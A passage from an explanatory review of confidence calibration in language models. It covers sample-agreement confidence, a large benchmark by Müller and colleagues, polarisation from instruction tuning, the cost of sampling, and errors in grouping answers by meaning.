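Models with small gaps were well calibrated. The large gaps and large calibration errors came from the runs with reasoning and from the smallest model answering in sentences. The pattern supports the theory, but it is based on 15 combinations from one model family and one question set. Much of the pattern also comes from the difference between reasoning and direct answers, so it is weaker evidence that the probe can predict smaller differences in calibration.

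The benchmark of Müller and colleagues seems at first to contradict these results. They collected 685,000 long answers to science and maths questions from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models, with ten samples per prompt. Of four confidence methods, they found only agreement among the samples well calibrated, and it remained so with extended reasoning. Stated confidence and P(True) were both mostly near the top of the scale. The fourth method multiplied the confidences of all the tokens, so its score fell towards zero on long answers.

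However, the benchmark measured something different from semantic confidence. About 595,000 of the answers were judgments of whether one listed option was correct, so the reasoning could lead to only two final answers. The other 90,000 were answers to calculation problems. Müller and colleagues also scored every sample, including those with minority answers, by how many of the other nine agreed with it.

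Suppose that seven of the ten verdicts on every option are right. Each right verdict matches six of the other nine and scores 0.67, while each wrong one matches two and scores 0.22. The scores separate right verdicts from wrong ones perfectly, but the ECE is 0.30. The majority verdict is always right, yet its share is only 0.70, which is the same underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found.

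The benchmark's main comparison used the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be 1 in this example. A high correlation shows that accuracy rises with agreement, but not that the two are equal. Müller and colleagues also report ECE and calibration curves, which are better evidence of calibration, but these too include the minority samples. The benchmark therefore supports agreement as a useful signal after reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the share of the most common answer is calibrated.

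On lettered questions, instruction tuning often pushed nearly all the probability onto one letter, an effect Müller and colleagues call polarisation. Mistral's models were an exception. Rescaling can correct ordinary overconfidence but not polarisation, because polarised scores differ too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. Repeated sampling can still reveal uncertainty after reasoning, because each sample can follow a different line of reasoning to a different answer.

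### Samples, groupings and familiar questions

The main practical drawback is the computation required. In Müller and colleagues' study, answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, averaged 2,403 tokens, so a single confidence based on ten samples takes about 24,000 tokens. Short answers require less computation. Lamb and colleagues varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 and found that calibration improved little beyond about ten, while ranking hardly changed. Aichberger and colleagues found that the probability of a single greedy answer does about as well as multiple samples for ranking short phrases.

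Grouping introduces its own errors. If the grouping model treats "Canberra, Australia" as a different answer from "Canberra", the semantic confidence falls from 0.70 to 0.55. If it merges Canberra with Sydney because both are Australian cities, the confidence rises to 0.975. Drawing more samples does not correct either mistake.

Sometimes there is no single correct grouping. "May 1980" and "June 1980" are both consistent with "1980" but not with each other. A method that builds groups around the first answer it processes would put all three together if it started from "1980", but not if it started from "May 1980". The right level of detail depends on the question, and the grader has to use the same level, or the confidence might be for the year while the grade is for the month. Nakkiran and colleagues reduce this risk by applying the same function $B$ to the model's answers and to the reference.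 Numbers and names are easier to group than explanations, so adding up wordings works best for short answers.

Calibration also depends on how closely the questions resemble the text the model learned from. Nakkiran and colleagues expect even base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, because its questions target common misconceptions. If most of the text about a topic repeats the same mistake, a model can give that mistake in all 50 samples and have a semantic confidence of 1. An unusual prompt may cause similar problems, and all the base models in the experiments had five solved examples in their prompts.

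Ambiguous questions can cause the opposite error. In the Georgia example, grouping by meaning correctly puts Tbilisi and Atlanta in separate groups, so the semantic confidence stays at 0.5 even if the grader accepts both.
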